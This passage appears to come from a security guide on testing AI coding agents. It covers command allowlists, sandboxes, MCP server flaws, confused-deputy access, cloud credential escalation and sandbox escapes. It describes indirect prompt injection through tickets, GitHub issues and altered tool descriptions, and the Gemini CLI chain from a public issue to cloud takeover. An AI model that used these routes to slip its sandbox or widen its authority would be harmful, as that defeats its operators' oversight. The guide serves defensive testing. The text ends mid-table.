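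Structured arguments help less if the rule checks only the start of the list. Codex compares a command's arguments with a prefix, such as a program's name and its first instruction, and accepts whatever follows. Such a rule is safe only if no later option can write files or start another program.

The company should remove general-purpose programs from the allowlist, including interpreters, shells and programs that exist to start other programs. When Claude Code enters its automatic mode, it suspends rules that allow these programs because such rules would let commands avoid review. Anthropic admits that its list of these programs is incomplete. If the agent occasionally needs Python, the company can approve a single script, stored at a fixed location where the agent can't edit it.

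None of these rules controls a program once it's running. Permission rules govern tool calls, "not the processes they start", according to lecture slides from UT Austin. A test suite may start a helper program, which may start another, but only the original request passes through the harness. Anthropic's documentation states that a deny rule for a shell command isn't a security boundary around the program it names.

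The operating system can apply the same file and network limits to all these child processes, as Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* describes. A company needs both limits because, according to Anthropic, an agent with open network access could send out private keys, and one with open file access could easily escape the sandbox and reach the network.

The invented company's test container should hold no cloud credentials and should be able to connect only to the company's package store. The build file that deleted a Plandex user's credentials would then have none to delete. Approved commands should also run inside the container, because the attack on Codex relied partly on a command that was exempt from the sandbox.

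As a quick improvement for teams that still run agents directly on a laptop, Adversa AI suggests giving the agent a temporary home folder so that programs don't find the user's keys in the usual place. This is worth doing, but a hostile program can still open the real folder if it knows the full path and the operating system allows it.

A container also doesn't stop hostile code inside it from altering the repository copy or making a failing test appear to pass. The company should therefore review the agent's changes outside the container and build each release in a clean environment from the reviewed code.

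### Testing the gate

Testers start with the list of commands that run without approval, including those allowed by rules that individual users have saved. Trail of Bits recommends comparing the list with GTFOBins and LOLBins, two public catalogues of legitimate programs that attackers can misuse. Testers can then ask the agent to run a listed command with a harmless option, such as the one that prints the program's help text. If the help text comes back, the model can pass options to the program.

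For stronger evidence, the testers again replace the model with a script. It proposes commands, some of them disguised, that would each create a harmless marker file in a folder where the agent shouldn't write. The testers check for the file from outside the container. They also send an ordinary permitted command as a control and, if anyone at the company uses automatic approval, repeat the disguised commands with it turned on. The company can keep these commands and rerun them whenever the harness changes.

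To test installation, the testers put a package in a private copy of the company's package store. The package's installation script tries to write a marker outside the workspace and contact a server that the testers own. The file system and the network records show whether either attempt worked. If the agent can install the package and both attempts fail, the sandbox contained the script, but the list of reviewed packages failed to block the installation.

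The agreed scope excludes attempts to deceive employees, so the testers can't send someone a dangerous prompt during normal work to see whether they approve it. But the testers can check the logs for how many prompts each person answers, how often they refuse, and how long they take. If someone approved 200 commands in an afternoon, each within a second, the company shouldn't count that person's approval as a control.

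## What goes wrong when an agent can call APIs and connected tools?

The invented company can run its agent's shell in a container, but an API call leaves the container by design. When the agent requests a record from the ticket system, the request goes to the vendor's machines, where software accepts or rejects it, usually based on the credential sent with it. Testers therefore need to know whose credential it is.

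### Whose authority does a call carry?

A program usually identifies itself to an API with a token, a string of characters that stands in for a password and carries a set of permissions. Many services let a person grant a program limited access to their account through OAuth, a standard protocol that gives the program a token instead of the password. If an employee asks an agent that has this access to their account for a file, the file service applies the employee's permissions and records the employee's name in its log.

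The fictional company's agent instead has its own account in the ticket system. The system applies the agent's permissions no matter who gave the instruction, and it records only the agent in its log.

Other companies use a service account that belongs to no particular person and is shared by several programs. The account needs every permission that any of those programs needs. Someone who finds a strange request in the log can't tell from the account which program sent it, let alone which person prompted it.

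When an agent uses an MCP server, the harness sends the tool call to the server, which makes its own request to the database or service behind it, often with a credential from the server's settings. The harness may be able to identify the trainee who asked for the record, but the request that reaches the database identifies only the server's account.

### One agent, two users

An agent can become a confused deputy, tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it, even without planted text.

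Suppose Asha and Ben both give the agent instructions in the company's staff chat. Ben manages large customers and can read their contracts in the ticket system. Asha is a temporary worker on the support desk and doesn't have permission to read them. The agent's account can read everything because the agent serves them both.

1. Asha asks the agent what discount a customer gets.
2. The model proposes an API call to fetch the customer's contract.
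3. The harness allows the call because its rules permit the agent to read records.
4. The ticket system sees that the agent's account can read contracts, and returns this one.
5. The agent tells Asha the discount.

Every component followed its rules, but Asha got information that she couldn't have accessed directly in the ticket system. The request to the ticket system didn't identify her, so the system couldn't check her permissions. The company could instruct the model not to show contracts to temporary staff, but Asha might persuade it to make an exception.

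If the agent used Asha's own token, the ticket system would refuse the request in step 4, which would protect Ben's data from her. Using each user's own token is usually the right fix, but it doesn't stop indirect prompt injection. Suppose Ben asks for a summary of the morning's tickets, and a stranger's ticket contains an instruction to copy a contract into the agent's reply. The agent fetches the contract with Ben's token, and the ticket system allows the request because Ben has permission to read the contract.

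Where a service can't give each user a token, the MCP server can pass on the user's name instead. Teradata's database MCP server can verify the user at the start of a session and then run queries through a service account in that user's name, according to documentation reproduced on Glama, a directory of MCP servers. The documentation also describes a development-only setting that lets the caller state which database user to act as. Testers should check that this setting hasn't been left on, because it would let Asha act as Ben by supplying his name.

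### Four tests of authority

To test whether one user can obtain another's data, the testers create two staff accounts with different permissions and an invented contract that only one account can read. The contract contains a unique code. They then use the other account to request the contract, first directly from the ticket system and then through the agent. If only the agent returns the code, it is acting as a confused deputy. If both requests succeed, the ticket system's own permissions are wrong.

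Testers should repeat the test after the authorised user has asked the agent for the contract. The agent may have kept a copy in its memory or in a shared conversation. It could then answer the unauthorised user without calling the ticket system, so that system could not block the request.

A server can correctly authenticate a caller, establishing who it is, but fail to check whether that caller is authorised to perform a particular action on a particular item. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-51006 · Doobidoo · Mcp-Memory-Service* (2026) describes this flaw in a program that stores memories for AI applications. The program's MCP interface required only read permission for every request, so a client with a read-only token could also store and delete memories. Its ordinary web interface did require write permission for those operations. Version 10.65.3 fixed the flaw.

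Testers can look for similar faults by calling every tool through every interface the server offers, using the weakest valid token. They can also withdraw a user's permission during a session and then repeat a call that worked before.

The testers compare the token's permissions with the calls in the agent's logs to see whether the token allows more than the task needs. The agent in the invented example reads and answers tickets. If its token can also delete tickets or export the customer list, the testers confirm this by using the token directly on the test copy. They also check when the token expires and whether other services accept it. Cloud roles can be too broad in the same way, and the potential damage is greater.

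Restricting network egress to approved services doesn't stop an agent from leaking data if outsiders can read what it writes to those services. For example, the ticket system is an approved service, and anyone who files a ticket can read the reply. The agent might also put private data in a public link, a calendar invitation or a shared document. If it can choose which credential to use, it might even upload the data to the attacker's account on an approved service.

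The testers therefore list every API operation that writes or sends something and work out who can read the result. They replace the model with the script from earlier tests, have it send a planted code through each operation, and check whether an outsider's account can see the code. A filter that searches outgoing text for private data may miss a paraphrase or an encoded copy, so it is safer for ordinary software to set the recipient and limit which records the agent can use in a reply. A person can approve anything that goes to a new recipient.

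### Old web flaws in MCP servers

MCP servers receive requests from other programs, and their developers make many of the same mistakes as website developers. Beretta, Carlock and Pease, writing for the software company Elastic, distinguish between local and remote servers. A local server runs code on the user's machine, so a flaw can endanger the whole machine. The main concern with a remote server is the data it can access.

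SQL injection is still common enough to test for in any server that queries a database. Datadog Security Labs found it in the reference MCP server for the Postgres database. The flaw let an attacker run arbitrary database commands, so Datadog advised against using the server where access had to be read-only. A database account without write permission would have blocked changes to the data even if the server passed on a malicious command.

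Akamai, which sells web infrastructure and security, found a similarly weak check in StarTree's MCP server for the Pinot database. The server checked only that a query began with SELECT, the SQL keyword for reading data, so a caller could read from any table. StarTree later added optional OAuth, but Akamai says the injection flaw remained in the code.

The server's default settings made this worse. According to GitLab's *CVE-2026-49257* (2026), versions up to 3.0.1 accepted connections from other machines without authentication and used the server's own database credentials to answer them. Anyone who could reach the server over the network could also change the database's structure and settings. GitLab's *GHSA-p7w7-4929-vpj5* (2026) reports that a server for the monitoring service Dynatrace similarly lacked authentication.

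Flaws can also combine across servers. Techzine's *Multiple vulnerabilities found in Anthropic's Git MCP server* describes three flaws in a server that Anthropic published as a model for other developers. One tool could create a repository anywhere on the disk, and another could open repositories outside the permitted list. A third passed unchecked text to Git, which allowed argument injection. If the agent also used the Filesystem MCP server, an attacker could combine these flaws to run shell commands. The security company Cyata reported the flaws in June 2025, and Anthropic released fixes in December, removing the tool that created repositories. Testers who examine each server separately could miss such a combination.

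Server-side request forgery (SSRF) is a flaw that lets an attacker make a server send requests to addresses the attacker chooses, which may include internal systems the attacker can't reach. Stanciuc (2026), in *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw*, reports a claim by researcher Syed Anas Mohiuddin that several organisations, including Google, JPMorgan and the French government's digital agency, had to fix the same SSRF flaw in their MCP servers.

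### Grafana and Dolt

Grafana displays measurements and logs from a company's systems, and its MCP server lets agents query them. *Valid, But Never Issued* (Fogel, 2026) describes two flaws that Pillar found in this server and reported on 2 August 2026.

The first was session spoofing, in which a caller invents or imitates the identifier that links the requests in one conversation. Grafana's server checked that an identifier had the right format, but not whether the server had issued it. The server also didn't authenticate incoming requests, so anyone who could reach it could make up an identifier and call its tools. It used its own service-account token to carry out these requests. In Pillar's test environment, a request reached a decoy Grafana service with that token, although the caller had supplied no credential.

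Grafana released version 1.1.0 on 10 August, adding optional authentication by a bearer token, which grants access to whoever presents it. An administrator has to turn authentication on after installing the new version. The server then rejects callers without a valid token before any tool runs. Grafana regarded the change as a security improvement rather than a vulnerability fix, because the server had never claimed to authenticate callers.

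The SSRF flaw was in a tool for sending requests to Grafana. The caller could send a request to a different destination, choose its type and content, and read the response. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header* (2026) describes an earlier flaw that let an attacker steal the server's token by making the server send it to an address the attacker chose. The first repair stopped the server from sending its token to other destinations, but the server could still contact them, which left the SSRF flaw.

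Pillar used the remaining flaw to obtain decoy credentials from an imitation cloud metadata service. Real metadata services supply temporary credentials to machines in the cloud, but Fogel points out that not every Grafana MCP server could reach one. Grafana Labs' *Grafana MCP server-side request forgery via X-Grafana-URL header (grafana_api_request)* (2026) rates the flaw's severity 9.1 out of 10 and lists version 1.1.0 as the fix.

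Authentication alone would not have fixed the SSRF flaw, because an employee with a valid token could still have used the server to reach systems they weren't allowed to access. Fogel recommends allowing only listed Grafana addresses and blocking internal ones. The server should look up the hostname's IP address and check it, then check again when it connects, because an attacker can point the hostname to a different address in between.

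Pillar's work on Grafana began with a flaw it had found in the MCP server for Dolt, a database that keeps a history of its changes. Fogel explains that the Dolt server appeared to reject unauthenticated requests but still passed their tool calls on for execution. One cause was that, by default, the server checked only the format of the session identifier. An outsider could therefore run database tools without logging in. The fix for this kind of fault is to authenticate the caller and stop processing the request as soon as this check fails.

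The Dolt case also shows why testers can't rely on an error message. They should send an unauthenticated request to add a harmless row to a test database, then check the database for the row.

### How common are these flaws?

For *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) searched eleven sources for MCP servers on the public internet and ran four scans in July 2026. The scans confirmed 640 different servers, and Padilla tested 414 of them with an automated program called Corvus. Corvus examined the servers' tool definitions and sent requests to the servers, looking for signs of a flaw, such as a changed response or an unusual delay.

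| Finding | Servers affected |
|---|---|
| Weakness in authentication, including no OAuth | 380 |
| Accepts malformed protocol messages | 52 |
| Signs of tool poisoning (hostile or altered tool definitions) | 47 |
| Command injection, including SQL injection | 38 |
| Accepts input that its own rules should exclude | 31 |
| SSRF | 29 |
| Lets callers manipulate the addresses of stored data | 24 |
| Prompt injection through tool output | 22 |
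| Exposes tokens | 18 |
| Signs of risk from outside components | 14 |

A server can appear in more than one row. Padilla manually verified and reported 68 vulnerabilities, so most of the findings in the table are automated and could include false alarms. Some verified findings also rely on indirect evidence. In one SSRF case, a request to a metadata service took 11.9 seconds instead of 0.3. That suggests the server tried to connect, but a blocked connection can also be slow, so the delay doesn't prove that an attacker could have obtained credentials.

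Of the tested servers, 91.8% lacked OAuth, but some of these used API keys or fixed tokens, so fewer were open to anyone. Padilla counted the open servers in only one scan, and found that 106 of 464 (about 23%) had tools that needed no credential. Across all 640 servers, 687 tools appeared to run shell commands without authentication. Some may have done so inside a sandbox, which would limit the harm.

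The sample is small compared with the 21,000 public MCP endpoints that the internet-scanning company Censys estimated in May. It also leaves out servers that rejected the initial requests, so it probably overstates the share that are unprotected. It doesn't cover local servers. Padilla worked alone and relied on the servers being publicly reachable, but a commissioned tester can't treat public access as permission.

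*A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

Public vulnerability records give a much smaller count than live scans. *Tracing MCP Security Vulnerabilities* (2026) started with 119 CVE records and found that only 24 described validated MCP vulnerabilities, partly because the abbreviation has other meanings. Most of the 24 were rated critical or high, and most involved command injection, path traversal (reaching files outside the permitted folders) or remote code execution. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) also searched the servers' own repositories and collected 53 vulnerabilities in 45 servers. Neither figure measures how common vulnerabilities are, because undiscovered flaws are not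 recorded.

### Tool descriptions and results

An MCP server's tool descriptions enter the context before the model calls any tool, so a malicious description can influence the model even if it never uses that tool. Trail of Bits' *Jumping the line* (2025) describes a malicious server that instructs the model to send the attacker a copy of any code it sees while the user works with a legitimate tool. An approval prompt for the malicious server's tools would not help, because the model doesn't have to call them.

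Tool results are untrusted too, because even a non-malicious server can return text written by a stranger. When the company approves a server, it vouches at most for the software, not for everything the software might return.

A server can also change a tool's description after the user has approved it, which security researchers call a rug pull. A tool that looked up exchange rates on Monday might have a description on Friday that includes a request for the user's files. Padilla's program tested for this by requesting the tool list twice, either 30 seconds apart or before and after using a tool. It reported a change only if the server had not announced it. An attacker could therefore avoid detection by this test by waiting a week or by announcing the change, as the protocol allows.

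The harness should therefore save a hash of the whole tool definition, including the description, at approval and compare it with a new hash each time it loads the tools. If the hashes differ, the harness should keep the tool off until a person has read the new definition. To test this, the testers connect a harmless MCP server of their own and have someone approve it. They then change the tool's description, first during a session and then between sessions, by adding a request to include a test label in every reply. The harness should block the altered tool both times, even if the model ignores the request.

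If a tool runs on a remote server, the server's owner can change what the tool does without changing its description, and the hash will still match. The company can avoid this by running its own reviewed copy of the server. If it has to use someone else's, it should share only the data and permissions the server needs.

### Where to put the fixes

The system that holds the data should check each user's permission on every call, because it receives requests from every route. Some companies also put a gateway in front of their MCP servers. LiteLLM's *MCP Zero Trust Auth (JWT Signer)* explains how its gateway can reject a caller whose token lacks required details, such as an employee number, before the request reaches the server.

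A gateway can also fail. On 2 September 2026, a flaw in LiteLLM became the first MCP vulnerability to enter the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, according to Digital Matters' *The First MCP Flaw in the KEV Catalog Was an Authentication Check* (2026). A fallback in the authentication code used an empty identity in place of a verified one and let the request continue. Such a mistake exposes any server that accepts everything the gateway forwards. The gateway and the server should each refuse a request when they can't establish who sent it.

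With narrow tokens, the invented company's agent would have one token that can read only the current ticket and that customer's records, and another that can only reply to that ticket. Both would expire when the job ends.

The company should also allow only reviewed versions of its MCP servers, as it does with packages. Because this can leave old flaws in place, someone has to follow the advisories. For example, anyone who pinned Grafana's server to 0.17.1 after the July advisory needed another update in August.

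The server should check every parameter, because other callers may bypass the harness. It can reject unknown fields, accept only approved destinations and send values to the database separately from commands. It also has to check what a valid value refers to, because a correctly formatted customer number can still belong to the wrong customer. Only comparing the number with the ticket will reveal that error.

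## What goes wrong when an agent holds cloud credentials?

A credential for the ticket system lets an agent read and answer tickets, while one for a cloud account can let it create machines, delete databases and give permissions to other programs. The invented company's agent has a cloud role that only allows it to read one storage bucket and start a deployment. Testers need to know how the agent gets that role's permissions and what other access the role could lead to.

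### How an agent gets cloud access

The oldest way to give a program cloud access is a stored key, a long string that the program keeps in a file or an environment variable. The key usually works from any machine until someone cancels it, so an attacker may still be able to use a copy that leaked months ago.

An agent on a developer's laptop may not need its own cloud key. When developers log in to cloud command-line tools, the tools save a token on the laptop, and an agent that runs those tools acts as the developer. Cohen and colleagues point out that coding agents often run on machines that hold cloud tokens and have access to live systems. Such an agent can delete a production database if the developer can, even though nobody decided to give it that power.

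An administrator can attach a role to a cloud machine. Programs on the machine then request temporary credentials from the metadata service at an internal address. Nobody has to store a key, but any program that can reach the address gets the same credentials, including one planted by an attacker.

Workload identity federation does a similar job for programs outside the cloud. Suppose the invented company runs a workflow, a scripted series of tasks, on GitHub. GitHub issues a signed token that identifies the repository and the workflow. The workflow presents this token to the cloud, which checks GitHub's signature and compares the token's details with rules the company has set. If they match, the cloud issues a short-lived token of its own. These checks identify the workflow, but they can't detect whether an agent in it has just read a stranger's instructions.

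### The permission graph

A permission graph maps what an identity can reach, directly or through other identities. Testers start with the agent's role and list what it can do itself, which other roles it can assume, and which services it can use to act on its behalf. They repeat this for every role and service they find until nothing new appears.

Direct permissions are the easiest to find because the cloud account lists them. Taking on another role is called "assuming a role" in AWS, and the Google Cloud equivalent is "impersonating a service account."

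Routes through services are harder to spot. AWS's PassRole permission lets its holder attach an existing role to a new resource. Elastic's *AWS Bedrock AgentCore Resource Created with IAM Execution Role* describes how an attacker who can also create resources in AgentCore, Amazon's service for running agents, could attach a powerful role to a new resource and run code there with the role's authority.

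| What the agent's role allows | What it leads to | Harmless test |
|---|---|---|
| Reading one bucket | The customer records in that bucket | Read a planted record, then try the second bucket |
| Starting a deployment | Potentially everything the deployment service can do | Have the build script record which role it runs under |
| Taking on another role, if a policy permits it | Everything that role can do | Request a token for the other role in the copied account |
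| Attaching a role to a new resource, if a policy permits it | Everything the attached role can do | Attach a role that can only read a planted file |

The invented agent's permission to start deployments could do more damage than its permission to read the bucket, even though the bucket holds customers' records. Starting a deployment doesn't itself let the agent read or change data, but the deployment service has its own role, which can replace the live product and read the product's database password. The service also runs a build script from the repository, which the agent can edit. An attacker who steers the agent could therefore alter the script, start a deployment and have the script run with the service's permissions.

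The cloud's permission list wouldn't show this route, because the right to edit the script belongs to the agent's repository account. Testers have to put both sets of permissions on the same graph. The company's required pre-release approval closes this route only if it also covers changes to the build script.

Shparaga and Hasson (2026), in *Double Agent*, found a close parallel in Vertex AI Agent Engine, where Google runs agents for its customers. A user with permission to update an agent could add code to one of its tools. When the tool ran, the code could obtain the credentials of a service agent, an account that Google manages so that its services can work in a customer's project. Those credentials gave access to chat sessions, agents' memories and files in storage buckets, even if the user had no permission to read them.

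### From a GitHub issue to a Google Cloud project

In August 2026, Pillar published a longer route that began with public text. Lisichkin (2026), in *A WIF Of Fresh Access*, examined the GitHub repository for Gemini CLI, Google's open-source coding agent. The public could file issues there, such as bug reports, and a GitHub workflow used Gemini CLI to sort them, much as the invented company's agent handles tickets.

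Pillar had already reported a critical flaw in Google's workflows. *My Agentic Trust Issues* (Lisichkin, May 2026) reports that an outsider could compromise the whole repository by filing one issue. Google responded by making Gemini CLI enforce its allowlist of tools even when the agent ran without asking for approval.

The workflow that sorted issues had an allowlist with one harmless command and a tool for reading files, but the list used an old setting name that the current version of Gemini CLI ignored. Because the workflow also approved tool calls automatically, the harness allowed every tool and any shell command. Lisichkin discovered this from the harness's log, which showed the rule it had actually applied. The settings file alone would have suggested that the agent was tightly restricted.

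The workflow connected to Google Cloud through workload identity federation. Its login step left a file on the runner, the temporary machine that ran the job. The file contained no permanent key, but while the job was running, someone who copied it could obtain a Google Cloud token for the workflow's service account. Each check could still succeed during an attack, because GitHub was running the approved workflow and Google Cloud had received GitHub's signature.

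A workflow that sorts issues needs few cloud permissions. But this workflow's service account could issue tokens for every other service account in the project, because Google's setup script had granted it that permission across the whole project. An attacker could so impersonate a default account with the Editor role, which can change most of a project's resources.

Lisichkin demonstrated the complete attack on a copy of the workflow in Pillar's lab, with the system prompt relaxed so that the model would reliably attempt the command. A member of Google's vulnerability reward programme separately confirmed that the real service account had the excessive permission. These findings are good evidence that the configuration allowed a takeover, but they don't show how often Gemini would have followed instructions planted in an issue under the original prompt.

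Google later said that the project was a dedicated sandbox for sorting issues, so the direct damage would probably have been limited. Other organisations may have risked greater damage. The setup script came with Google's official GitHub component for running Gemini CLI, and Google directed users to it in its documentation. Lisichkin doesn't say how many organisations used the script.

Pillar reported the problem on 11 June 2026, and Google had addressed the main issue by 17 June. Google tightened the limits on tools and added the credential file to a list of files that Gemini CLI should ignore. It also changed the setup script, which now grants permission to issue tokens for only one service account.

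The change to the permission is probably the most durable of these, because it limits the damage even if another attacker finds a way to run commands. But a new script doesn't change projects where the old one has already been run, so organisations that used the old script should look for the project-wide permission and remove it.

### What managed runtimes allow by default

Many companies pay a cloud provider to run their agents instead of running the harness themselves. These managed runtimes often come with tools that set up the agent's role automatically. AgentCore, one of these runtimes, also offers code interpreters, environments where an agent can run programs it has written.

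Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the role that AgentCore's starter toolkit created for each new agent. The role gave access to every agent's resources in the AWS account. An attacker who had compromised one agent could download the others' container images (packaged copies of their software), read or alter their memories, start them, and run code in any code interpreter. The attacker would need another agent's memory identifier to reach its memory, and the researchers found this identifier inside a downloaded image.

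BeyondTrust (2026) reports that the toolkit's documented default role could also read every S3 bucket in the account and had full access to Secrets Manager, where AWS customers store passwords. Other open-source examples used the same role, so a company could have adopted the role without using the toolkit.

A code interpreter can have its own role, separate from the agent's. In 2025, Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* showed that anyone with permission to run code in an interpreter, not just an agent, could use that role. Sonrai's follow-up, *Sandboxed to Compromised*, showed that the code could read the role's credentials even when the interpreter had restricted network access. Whoever ran the code could then use the credentials on another machine, where the interpreter's network limits didn't apply.

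Unit 42 also found that AgentCore's metadata service gave out credentials without requiring programs to first request a temporary code called a session token. If an agent's software had an SSRF flaw, an outsider might have used it to steal the credentials without running code on the machine.

Unit 42's *Double Agents* reports that the default service agent behind a Google Vertex AI agent could read every storage bucket in the customer's project and download private images of Google's own software. Its token also covered Gmail, Calendar and Drive, but by default the service agent lacked the separate permissions it needed to read anything there.

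Unit 42 obtained these credentials by deploying a malicious agent it had built. This threat is realistic if a company installs agents from strangers. An outsider who can only plant text for a legitimate agent to read would still have to make that agent run code or contact the metadata service.

Shparaga and Hasson found another fault in Vertex AI's version of Ray, a library for large computing jobs. Someone with a view-only role could open a command line with full control of a cluster's main machine. From there, they could get credentials to read and write data in the project.

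The providers' responses varied:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| AgentCore toolkit's broad role | AWS added a warning that the default roles are for development and testing |
| Interpreter credentials readable with restricted network access | AWS called this expected behaviour and published new guidance |
| Flaw in the interpreter's network limits, reported by BeyondTrust | AWS withdrew its first fix, decided not to make another, then fixed the flaw in April 2026 |
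| AgentCore metadata service without session tokens | AWS has required tokens for newly deployed agents since 14 February 2026, but code interpreters still accept requests without them by default |
| Vertex AI service agent with access to every bucket | Google revised its documentation and recommended that customers supply their own service account |
| Vertex AI's update and view permissions | Google said the services were "working as intended" and sent the report to its product team |

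AWS argues that customers are responsible for the roles they give an interpreter. That is fair for a company that writes its own policies, but people use a setup tool to avoid writing them. Someone whose prototype works has little reason to replace its role before launch. AWS's *Runtime Permissions* now directs toolkit users to a newer command-line tool, but AWS warns that the new tool's policies are also broad and meant for development and testing.

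The companies behind this research sell cloud security products, and their reports don't show how many live agents kept the default roles. Testers can check whether a client's agent did by comparing its role with the one the setup tool creates. Some defaults are strict. According to InfoQ (2026), sandboxes in Microsoft's Azure Container Apps block outgoing connections except to hosts the customer has allowed.

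### The limits of short-lived tokens

Machine roles and workload identity federation provide short-lived credentials. These are safer than stored keys because a token that someone finds in an old log will no longer work. But an expiry time doesn't limit what the token allows while it is valid.

Even if the hypothetical agent's token lasts only an hour, an attacker can start a release in seconds, and the altered product will keep running after the token expires. If the agent's role had broader permissions, the attacker could use the hour to copy a database or create a new account that doesn't expire.

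The attacker may also be able to get another token, because code that stays on a machine can keep requesting new credentials from the metadata service. In the Gemini CLI case, GitHub stopped accepting the job's token when the job ended, but an attacker who could run commands could keep the token valid for longer by keeping the job running.

Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* describes binding an agent's credentials through mutual TLS, a method in which both ends of a connection prove who they are. This partly addresses token theft, since a token copied to another machine should fail. It wouldn't stop an attacker who steers the agent where it normally runs, because those requests come from the right machine.

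### Limiting the agent's authority

The invented company should give each agent its own cloud identity, with only the permissions the agent needs. A shared identity would have the same faults as the shared service accounts some companies use for APIs. Google Cloud offers identities designed for agents. Unlike ordinary service accounts, they aren't shared between programs by default, other accounts can't impersonate them, and developers can't create long-lived keys for them.

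New types of identity can introduce new security flaws. Entra, Microsoft's identity service, had a role for administering agents' identities. The Hacker News (2026) reports that someone with this role could also take over the identities of programs unrelated to agents and use their permissions. According to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Entra ID's New AI Agent Roles Could Be Abused*, Microsoft received the report on 1 March 2026 and had patched the flaw in all its clouds by 9 April. A permission graph should therefore include the people and programs that can manage an agent's identity.

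#### Who may trigger the agent

AWS's *Understanding Credentials Management in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* advises that a role should have no more privileges than the users who can invoke the resource it belongs to, such as an agent's environment. An agent that reads public tickets needs a stricter limit, because a stranger who can't invoke it through the cloud account can still influence what it does. The agent's operator should ask which actions they would let a stranger request.

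By that standard, the invented company's ticket agent shouldn't be able to start a deployment. It could propose a code change and leave the approved release to a separate workflow with its own identity.

The company can enforce part of this in the cloud. GitHub's signed token identifies both the repository and the event that started the workflow, so the cloud can refuse to issue credentials to a workflow started by a public issue. Checking only the repository isn't enough, because the Gemini CLI attack ran in the right repository.

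Splitting the work between two agents is safe only if the less powerful one can't direct the other. Cybersecurity News' *A Malicious GitHub Issue Could Turn Google's AI Agent Against Its Own* (2026) describes a Google repository that used one agent for public requests and a more powerful one for trusted maintainers. An outsider could file an issue that made the public agent direct the more powerful one.

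On AWS, the company can also restrict who may run code in an interpreter. When Sonrai Security published its research, AgentCore didn't support resource policies, which are rules attached to a resource that list who may use it. Customers had to set limits across their whole organisation. In December 2025, Kamino found in *[Update] I tried Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Runtime* that AWS had added resource policies for AgentCore's Runtime and Gateway components. Testers should check whether the component they are examining supports them.

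#### Token brokers

A token broker is a separate service that keeps credentials away from the agent and issues narrow, short-lived tokens for particular jobs. Microsoft uses this design in an agent that manages Azure services. The environment where the agent runs code holds no credentials of its own. When the agent needs a tool, an isolated program alongside the environment gives that tool's process a short-lived token. Google Cloud has a similar service that can hold API keys and users' OAuth tokens for agents.

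The broker has to identify the user the agent is working for, and it shouldn't rely on the model for that information. AWS recommends that production systems issue agents' tokens based on a signed user token rather than a plain user name, which any caller could supply. At the invented company, the broker should likewise get the customer's identity from the ticket system.

A token may also remain usable after the operation it was approved for. Microsoft's *Security Overview* explains that the company's Azure agent can use a user's authority when its own permissions are insufficient. The user has to approve the operation, and the agent can then use that person's token for the rest of the task. Testers should check whether one approval lets the agent take further steps that the user never saw.

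Some agents don't need cloud tokens. Sonrai Security recommends putting predictable tasks into small functions that accept only a few values. The invented company could use such a function to look up a ticket-holder's record, so that the function, not the agent, has permission to read the bucket.

#### Separate accounts and logs

Most of the excessive permissions above applied only within one AWS account or Google Cloud project. A role that covers a whole account can do much less harm if the account contains nothing but the agent. Google's use of a separate project probably limited the harm in the Gemini CLI case. The separation fails if the agent can assume a role in another account, so testers should extend the permission graph across account boundaries.

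Audit logs can show which identity did what, but they don't prevent misuse. By default, AWS's logs record when someone creates a code interpreter but not when someone runs code in it. Customers have to turn on logging for code runs and pay to store the records. Even then, as Sonrai Security notes, actions taken with a stolen credential appear under the interpreter's identity and may look like its normal work. The only sign of theft may be an unfamiliar network address or a request the interpreter has never made before.

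Testers can check these logs using the harmless actions they have already taken. They ask the company's staff to find the build script recording its role and the agent trying the second bucket, and to identify the ticket that led to both events. The cloud's log will probably show only the role. Staff can trace the request further only if the harness records the ticket number beside each cloud call, in a log that the agent's role can't change.

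## How does code get out of an agent's sandbox?

The invented company runs its test suite in a container, and several fixes in the earlier sections work only if hostile code can't get out of it. A sandbox escape is any way that activity inside a sandbox causes an effect outside it that the policy should have prevented. Code can escape without breaking through anything, for example by leaving a file that a developer's editor later runs or by sending a customer's address to an unapproved server.

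### What each kind of sandbox isolates

Programs rely on the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open files, use the network and start other programs. Sandboxes differ in whether the agent's code uses the same kernel as the host, the machine running the sandbox.

| Type | What it isolates | Does it share the host's kernel? |
|---|---|---|
| Checks in the application | Nothing once a program is running, since the harness only accepts or refuses tool calls | Yes |
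| Operating-system profile | A process and its children, by limiting what they can ask the kernel to do | Yes |
| Container | A program's view of files, other processes and the network | Yes |
| User-space kernel | A program's requests, most of which a substitute kernel answers | Partly, because the substitute runs on the host's kernel |
| Virtual machine | A whole operating system with its own kernel | No, but the host's kernel still runs the machine and carries its network traffic |

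*Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt* (Lisichkin, 2026) reports that coding agents on Macs almost always use an operating-system profile as their sandbox. Seatbelt, Apple's sandboxing engine, applies a list of rules to a process from the moment it starts, but the process still runs directly on the user's machine.

The host's kernel makes a container look like a separate computer to the code inside it, so an attacker who takes control of the kernel can escape the container. A user-space kernel such as Google's gVisor reduces this risk. It is an ordinary program that handles most of the requests the code would otherwise make to the host's kernel, which leaves hostile code much less of that kernel to attack.

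The cloud company Vercel sells a sandbox built on microVMs, which are small virtual machines that start quickly. Like any virtual machine, each microVM has its own kernel, called the guest kernel. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* reports that the customer's code runs in a container inside each microVM, but Vercel treats only the microVM as the security boundary. The firewall is on the host, where code in the sandbox can't turn it off.

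A sandbox can isolate files well and the network badly. TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, by the chief executive of the software vendor Coder, describes a taxonomy from March 2026 that scores seven layers separately, including files, network and credentials. A layer scores 0 if nothing enforces the limit, 1 if the program can ignore it, and 2 if the program can't get around it but an operator could change it. It scores 3 if the kernel enforces the limit irreversibly and 4 if the limit is structural. The invented company's container might score 3 for files but only 1 for the network, if the only network restriction is a proxy setting that programs can ignore. The taxonomy is still under review, but it gives testers a reason to ask about each layer, not only whether the agent runs in a sandbox.

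### Pillar's findings

In July 2026, Pillar published seven findings about Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI and Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. One concerned the Git command that Codex trusted by name. The table shows the other six.

| Product | Boundary that failed | General cause | Vendor's response |
|---|---|---|---|
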